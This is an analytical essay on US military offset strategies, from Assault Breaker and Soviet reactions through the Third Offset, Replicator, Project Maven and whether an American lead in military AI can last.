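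### What Soviet officers wrote, and when

Work gave two versions of how Moscow reacted to Assault Breaker. In January 2015 he dated the successful demonstration to 1982, which fits the record of the last tests at White Sands, and said that it gave the Soviets pause. That December he dated it to 1977, the year before the programme began. He said that the Soviets then held a big exercise based on what they thought had happened, which "really shook them up", and that within five years the head of their General Staff concluded that guided conventional weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as tactical nuclear weapons. "The game was over," Work said, and this "unquestionably" helped end the Cold War.

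The officer was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov. The wrong date is probably a slip, since Brown and Perry took office in 1977, but it changes the order of events. The best guide to that order is "The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution", a chapter in Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010). The table shows his chronology beside the American one.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
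|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Brown and Perry take office | Ogarkov becomes chief of the General Staff |
| 1978 | DARPA begins Assault Breaker | Military intelligence warns that NATO may achieve a technological surprise |
| 1979 | Component tests begin | The first, rather obscure, mention of a "reconnaissance-fire complex" appears |
| 1980–81 | Missiles first fly at White Sands | The exercises Yug-80 and Zapad-81 try out new concepts |
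| 1982 | Five submunitions hit five parked tanks | A Warsaw Pact exercise responds to American plans for conventional war |
| 1983 | | Zapad-83 trains troops for a war in which both sides have precision weapons |
| 1984 | The Army and Air Force divide up the programme | Ogarkov loses his post in September |

Work claims that Soviet officers took the technology seriously, that they did so because of Assault Breaker, and that Soviet policy changed as a result.

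There is plenty of evidence that the Soviet military took Western precision weapons seriously. In May 1984 Ogarkov wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that a "qualitative leap" in conventional weapons would inevitably change how armies prepared and conducted operations. According to Adamsky, Soviet theorists thought that precision strikes, combined with timely detection of targets, approached the effectiveness of tactical nuclear weapons. They called this combination the reconnaissance-strike complex, a battle network that finds targets and hits them with precision weapons almost at once. A reconnaissance-fire complex was the shorter-range version. Public Soviet articles should be read with some caution, because Moscow was campaigning against NATO's plans at the time, hoping to divide the allies and justify its own arms spending. But officers also discussed Western precision weapons at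 length in the General Staff's classified journal, where they had less reason to write propaganda.

It is harder to credit Assault Breaker with causing this. Adamsky finds that the Soviet theory grew out of two discussions. One started in the mid-1970s, before the West had settled on its deep-strike doctrines, and asked how electronics, lasers and other new technologies would change war. Its participants believed that a third revolution in twentieth-century warfare had begun, following mechanisation and nuclear weapons. They also revived a 1930s Soviet theory about striking an enemy through the whole depth of his forces, and Ogarkov wrote an encyclopedia article on it in 1976. The other was about how to counter the new Western weapons and doctrines. Adamsky considers both discussions necessary to the final theory, so Western technology was an important influence but not the origin.

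In November 1985 Major General I. Vorob'yev wrote in *Red Star* that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target, and that troops had to move away or protect themselves within that time. No such system existed, because the American services had divided up the programme 18 months earlier. Adamsky cites American sources who believed that the Soviets, studying the early tests, gave the US military far more credit than it deserved.

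This partly supports Work, since it suggests that a prototype can worry an opponent long before there is a usable weapon. But the Soviets were also studying Western doctrine and NATO exercises. Much of their theory and two major exercises came before the five hits of 1982, so this single demonstration cannot have had the effect Work described.

Soviet military planning did change. The exercise Work had in mind may have been one of the Zapad series, although Adamsky says these tested the Soviets' own ideas, which a deputy of Ogarkov's operations directorate had drafted in a classified five-volume work. From 1984 the Soviets held large exercises in strategic defence, which they had long neglected. They also planned to send armoured groups deep into NATO territory early in a war, before the West could attack the later waves. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some Western observers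 thought the Soviets were already moving more combat power to the first wave. If they were right, weapons meant for attacking the later waves would have had fewer targets.

Work tended to count such adaptation as success. At Brookings he argued that the First Offset had worked because it made the Soviets change how they planned to attack. Adamsky agrees that the Soviets arranged their forces in waves to survive nuclear strikes. But the Second Offset then had to counter those waves. A change in an opponent's plans shows that he took the threat seriously, but it may not make the defender safer.

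Accounts of what Ogarkov wanted differ. Tomes, in War on the Rocks, writes that after learning of the American advances he recommended a "strategic pause" in buying weapons. Adamsky describes a General Staff that wanted a larger budget and more say over industry to match the West. Both could be true if Ogarkov wanted to stop buying old designs and pay for new ones. He did not get his way. He had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over procurement and the invasion of Afghanistan, and lost his post in September 1984. The Soviet economy could not produce enough of the new weapons, and Gorbachev's government would not pay for the programme.

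Work was therefore right that the Soviet Union could not copy the American approach. He had much less basis for linking Assault Breaker to the end of the Cold War. The leaders who ended it had rejected the military's expensive answer to precision weapons, a decision Adamsky attributes to politics and economic collapse. The sense of falling behind may have added to the pressure for reform, but Work presented that possibility as beyond question.

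Using Soviet alarm to measure what Assault Breaker achieved is also somewhat circular. Soviet writers drew large conclusions from American tests, and American analysts then studied those writings and adopted parts of the theory. Work said at Brookings that the Soviets understood the importance of battle networks in 1984, and that the United States understood it only after the Gulf War.

### Was there a Second Offset?

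Work's argument assumes that the Pentagon had carried out a Second Offset that it could now follow with a third. Yet Brimley, who shared Work's view, wrote in 2015 that analysts had only "begun to refer to" the Cold War strategies as first and second offsets. Accounts also differ on what the Second Offset included. Brimley included guided munitions, surveillance systems, stealth aircraft and space systems. At Brookings, Work also mentioned the all-volunteer force and closer cooperation between the services. Several of these had separate origins, so a sceptic could say that later writers picked out the programmes that had succeeded and called them a strategy.

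But Brown and Perry did speak of an "Offset Strategy" at the time, a term Work credited to Perry and his aide Paul Kaminski. Perry's 1978 testimony and Brown's backing also show that the two men were pursuing a common aim.

This is good evidence that the policy was deliberate, but not that a single plan produced all the systems now listed under it, some of which they had inherited. Work called his offset the third from the start, before experiments had shown which parts would succeed. At Brookings he said that planners had more or less known where the first two offsets were heading, because they had a single competitor, but that "we don't know the destination" of the third.

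## What became of the Third Offset and the AI programmes that followed

The Third Offset barely outlasted Work's time in office. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) concluded that it had produced no capabilities that offset those of China and Russia, and they thought it far from clear that anything it had started ever would. They still counted it a success because it changed how the Pentagon thought about its rivals and about buying technology. They wrote the history at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, for the Pentagon's own history office, and relied heavily on interviews with participants.

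### New offices and small projects

Work promoted the effort through two groups. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, made up of 15 to 20 senior people from the services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies, met every quarter. A lower-level group, the Breakfast Club, met twice a month to prepare the panel's business. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, told the RAND historians that about a third of the club's members believed in the Third Offset at the start, another third were curious sceptics, and the rest came because they had orders to.

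Much of the visible work happened in two offices that Ashton Carter had championed, first as deputy secretary and then as secretary of defense. The Strategic Capabilities Office, founded in 2012, looked for new uses for existing weapons, and its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Its best-known project adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to hit ships as well. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, bought from technology companies and took an average of 60 days to get from a request to a contract. When Navy SEALs asked for robust body armour to protect the first person through a door, DIUx steered them to five engineers from MIT. Under a $1.5 million contract, the engineers built a small drone that could map a room and show where people were. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx at the time, said the real value of such projects was showing the Pentagon that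 it could do business differently.

The small scale was deliberate. According to Greg Grant, Work had learned from William Perry that the services had commitments years ahead, and that a series of small successes would persuade them better than an order. But small projects could do little to change the military balance in the Pacific. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Work on China’s Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), Work said officials had moved $20 billion of a $3 trillion defence programme into advanced capabilities in 2016 and 2017. That is less than 1 percent, and Work did not think it was enough.

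The services resisted, as they had with Assault Breaker, because they feared that new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who worked on the Third Offset, defended the Navy to the RAND historians. He said it accepted the need for new capabilities but also had to maintain its existing fleet, and could not change much unless it was willing to "stop doing something".

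Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired the panel only once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. DIUx and the Strategic Capabilities Office survived as permanent parts of the Pentagon.

Work's circle cites the 2018 National Defense Strategy as proof that the Third Offset succeeded. The strategy put competition between states ahead of terrorism, called China a strategic competitor, and named AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Four years earlier, the White House had discouraged such language about China. Elbridge Colby, a senior official for strategy under Secretary James Mattis, told RAND that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset".

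Colby's testimony carries more weight than that of Work's own aides, but Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show a direct link and that the change might have happened anyway. China was building up islands in the South China Sea and Russia had seized Crimea, so officials had other reasons to change their minds. The document was also only a statement of priorities. Work liked it, but said in June 2018 that he had yet to see new units or major changes in what the Pentagon was buying.

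### Hasik's criticism

James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, thought the problem went deeper than slow adoption. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) argued that a good strategy needs an "economical theory of victory", an account of how limited resources will defeat or deter a particular opponent, and that adding more technology does not supply one. *Is the U.S. Military’s Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?*, an article in War on the Rocks, argued that Eisenhower's nuclear forces, though very expensive, cost less than the large standing army the United States would otherwise have needed, and that the Third Offset offered no comparable saving.

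Hasik doubted that AI addressed China's main advantages, its many missiles and its closeness to the likely battlefield. AI might help a ship's crew decide faster during a missile attack, but the ship would still carry a limited number of interceptors, and these often cost more than the missiles they stop. Lasers and electromagnetic guns could change that cost imbalance, though engineers had been promising both for about 50 years.

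Hasik also thought the technology might help China more than the United States. American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large stocks of supplies, all of which make good targets for smarter weapons once those become widely available. He compared this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every earlier battleship outdated and so gave Germany some hope of catching up with a navy that had far more of them.

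Hasik granted that the Second Offset had also bet on immature technology and succeeded. His alternative was to stay out of range of most Chinese missiles and block China's sea trade from a distance until economic pressure ended the war. This would need no new inventions, but it would be slow, and it would rely on deterrence by punishment rather than denial. A blockade might do little to reassure an ally that China could overrun in a few weeks.

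In Small Wars Journal in November 2025, Greg Grant answered the complaint about technology by asking what other advantage American forces could expect to have when they would be outnumbered and fighting far from home. His argument explains why Work wanted a technological lead, but it does not show that AI would provide one. Grant also described the Third Offset as "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy", which concedes part of Hasik's point.

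### Was China offsetting the United States?

At the annual CNAS conference in June 2018, Work, who had spent four years asking how the United States could offset China, asked whether China was already offsetting the United States. "Maybe I was wrong", he said afterwards, to talk about a third offset in a way that implied there was plenty of time. He did not think the United States had fallen behind overall, but he thought its lead was shrinking.

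Work and Greg Grant developed the idea in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). They described a Chinese plan to compete at first from a position of inferiority, then reach rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, and finally overtake the United States. It had five lines of effort:

- acquiring foreign technology through espionage, and sharing technology between civilian and military industry
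- breaking up the American battle network, which Chinese writers call "systems destruction warfare"
- striking first, with large numbers of long-range missiles
- keeping some weapons secret until a war starts
- leading the world in AI and putting it to military use

China could also afford to compete. Its defence spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015. By 2017 its economy was about 63 percent the size of America's, while the Soviet economy had peaked at roughly 40 percent.

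The effort to break up battle networks threatened the fielded descendants of Assault Breaker. Work said in *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview with *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, that China had missiles that could shoot down radar aircraft such as JSTARS. He called the cancellation of JSTARS the first sign that the Pentagon was serious about moving to systems that could survive. He expected a scattered mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and other platforms, with a good deal of AI, to replace JSTARS.

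Work and Grant admitted that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims in these terms. They inferred a plan from what China had bought and how it trained, with "the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight may partly explain why the phases look so neat, as it does for the history of the Second Offset. They also repeated that all the components of Assault Breaker "came together in 1982", although a ground radar had stood in for Pave Mover in the last tests. Their warning does not depend on a master plan, though, because the Chinese missiles are just as dangerous if several separate programmes produced them.

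Work's comments on AI were more awkward for his earlier case. By October 2018 he believed that China had reached broad parity with the United States in computer vision, machine learning and language processing. He also pointed out that satellites could count Soviet forces but cannot see the software inside a weapon or a command post, so neither side would know how good the other's AI was until someone used it. If so, AI will be hard to use as a deterrent, because the opponent has to believe in an advantage he cannot see.

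### Assault Breaker II

In November 2016 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, which had backed the original Assault Breaker concept 40 years earlier, to study ways to defeat the defences that Russia and China had built to keep American forces at a distance. The board's *Study on Countering Anti-access Systems with Longer Range and Standoff Capabilities* (2018), subtitled "Assault Breaker II", made nine classified recommendations for combining new long-range weapons, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. The aim was "stunting the enemy’s advances early on during a conflict".

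DARPA took up the project. Doubleday (May 2019) reported in *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations* that the project was to provide the technical basis for multi-domain operations, in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace attack together. Aviation Week's *DARPA Revives Cold War Breakthrough For Russia and China War Scenario* described the original programme as the template for the project.

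The new programme's aim is public, but its concept is classified. Outsiders have nothing like the audit and test record of the first Assault Breaker, and cannot tell whether the second has solved the old problem of keeping all the links working under attack. Secrecy may protect an advantage in war, but it also means giving up the public demonstration that Work considered the original's greatest achievement, unless the Pentagon decides to show China some of the results.

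### Replicator and cheap mass

Work thought hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were impressive but far too expensive to buy in large numbers. Greg Grant recalls that Work wanted cheap autonomous systems instead, because only these could deliver precision on a large scale, and that this was one of the harder ideas to persuade people in the Pentagon to accept.

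Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in August 2023, put the idea into practice. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. This came closer than the Third Offset to what Hasik had asked for, because Hicks named the advantage to be offset and proposed an affordable way to offset it. But when the deadline passed in August 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

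The best argument for the concept comes from Ukraine, where Grant had spent much of the previous two years with front-line units when he was interviewed. Ukrainian soldiers say that small drones and the mines they drop account for 90 percent of destroyed vehicles. Grant describes how AI helps when the enemy jams the radio link between pilot and drone. The pilot taps a target on the screen, software draws a box around it, and the drone then steers itself. This is easier than what Assault Breaker's submunitions had to do, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

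This is less certain to work in the Pacific. The drones Grant describes respond to attacks within tens of kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Greater range requires more fuel, a larger airframe and usually better navigation, so each drone costs more and the Pentagon can afford fewer.

### Project Maven

Project Maven has gone further than either of these programmes. Work set it up in April 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video from Iraq and Syria than they could watch. Software would pick out objects in the footage so that the analysts could concentrate on what mattered. Grant says that most Pentagon AI at the time was "hobby projects", and that Work wanted to give troops something useful quickly.

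Project Maven soon showed how much the Pentagon depended on companies. Google worked on it but withdrew after employees protested in 2018 against taking part in what they called "the business of war". Gentile and colleagues call this a blow to the idea that civilian firms would supply the new offset. Other firms were still willing, and Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them.

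There is good evidence that Maven saves time and labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to match the output of the targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In February 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that one officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

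Manson also reported that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. As an illustration, if these rates applied to every target approved in an hour, people working alone would get about 25 right and 5 wrong, and Maven would get 48 right and 32 wrong. In practice an officer checks what the software proposes, which should catch many of the errors, but working faster leaves less time for each check. The figures also predate the system's use in a major war, and both the software and its models have changed since.

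In 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System together with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in Operation Epic Fury against Iran. This shows that commanders were ready to use commercial AI in a large campaign, nine years after Maven began with drone video. The number of targets struck in a day would measure speed, but measuring accuracy would require knowing how many proposed targets people rejected and how many of the places hit were what the system had indicated. Maven's effect on the war is even harder to isolate, because the United States would have had far stronger air forces than Iran regardless. The campaign also did not test Work's argument, which concerned a war against an equal that could attack the network itself.

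### Could an AI lead last?

Some of the Third Offset's supporters saw early that rivals might have access to the same technology. In October 2014, a month before Hagel's speech, CNAS's *Technology strategy then and now* noted that the United States no longer had unique access to new technology. CNA, a separate research organisation, observed that companies were developing nearly all of the Third Offset's key technology.

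A rival can buy commercial AI, steal it, or copy published methods. It can also distil a leading model, which means training a cheaper one on the leading model's answers. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind the leading American ones. Russia or Iran could also use them without developing their own.

Hasik notes that Work had expected a shorter lead from the start. Work argued that moving first was still an advantage. On this view, a country that copies each advance is always a step behind. In 2018 he said that the United States had been first with guided weapons and had benefited for 20 years, and that China now hoped to do the same with AI.

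But a lead of some months is very different from one of 20 years, and its military value depends on how quickly the armed forces can put a new model to use. Even DIUx, which was fast by Pentagon standards, took about 60 days to agree a contract and expected delivery within six months. An army that took several years to adopt a model could lose its whole lead before any soldier used the model.

Work still sought a more lasting lead. In 2022 he and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, promoted Offset-X, a proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group Schmidt had founded. According to 19FortyFive's *Offset-X* (2022), the proposal aimed at "achieving and maintaining military-technological superiority over all potential adversaries". The government did not adopt it as an official programme.

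A better reply to the problem of copying is that organisation and training spread more slowly than software, and a rival does not acquire them by downloading a model. Hasik wrote that machine learning would be "no substitute for organizational learning", and wanted junior officers to have more freedom to act. Work wanted a dedicated opposing force to try to bring down American networks in every exercise, much as the Navy's Top Gun school had trained pilots against realistic opponents.

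Grant's account of Ukraine partly supports the argument. Ukrainian brigades have workshops just behind the front, pilots report problems directly to manufacturers, and engineers routinely change software to defeat new jamming within 48 hours. A foreign army could not buy that arrangement. But Russia has learned under the same pressure and is expanding its specialised drone units, the best known of which is Rubicon. Grant worries that the Russians now have years of experience in this kind of fighting, while NATO's armies have none.
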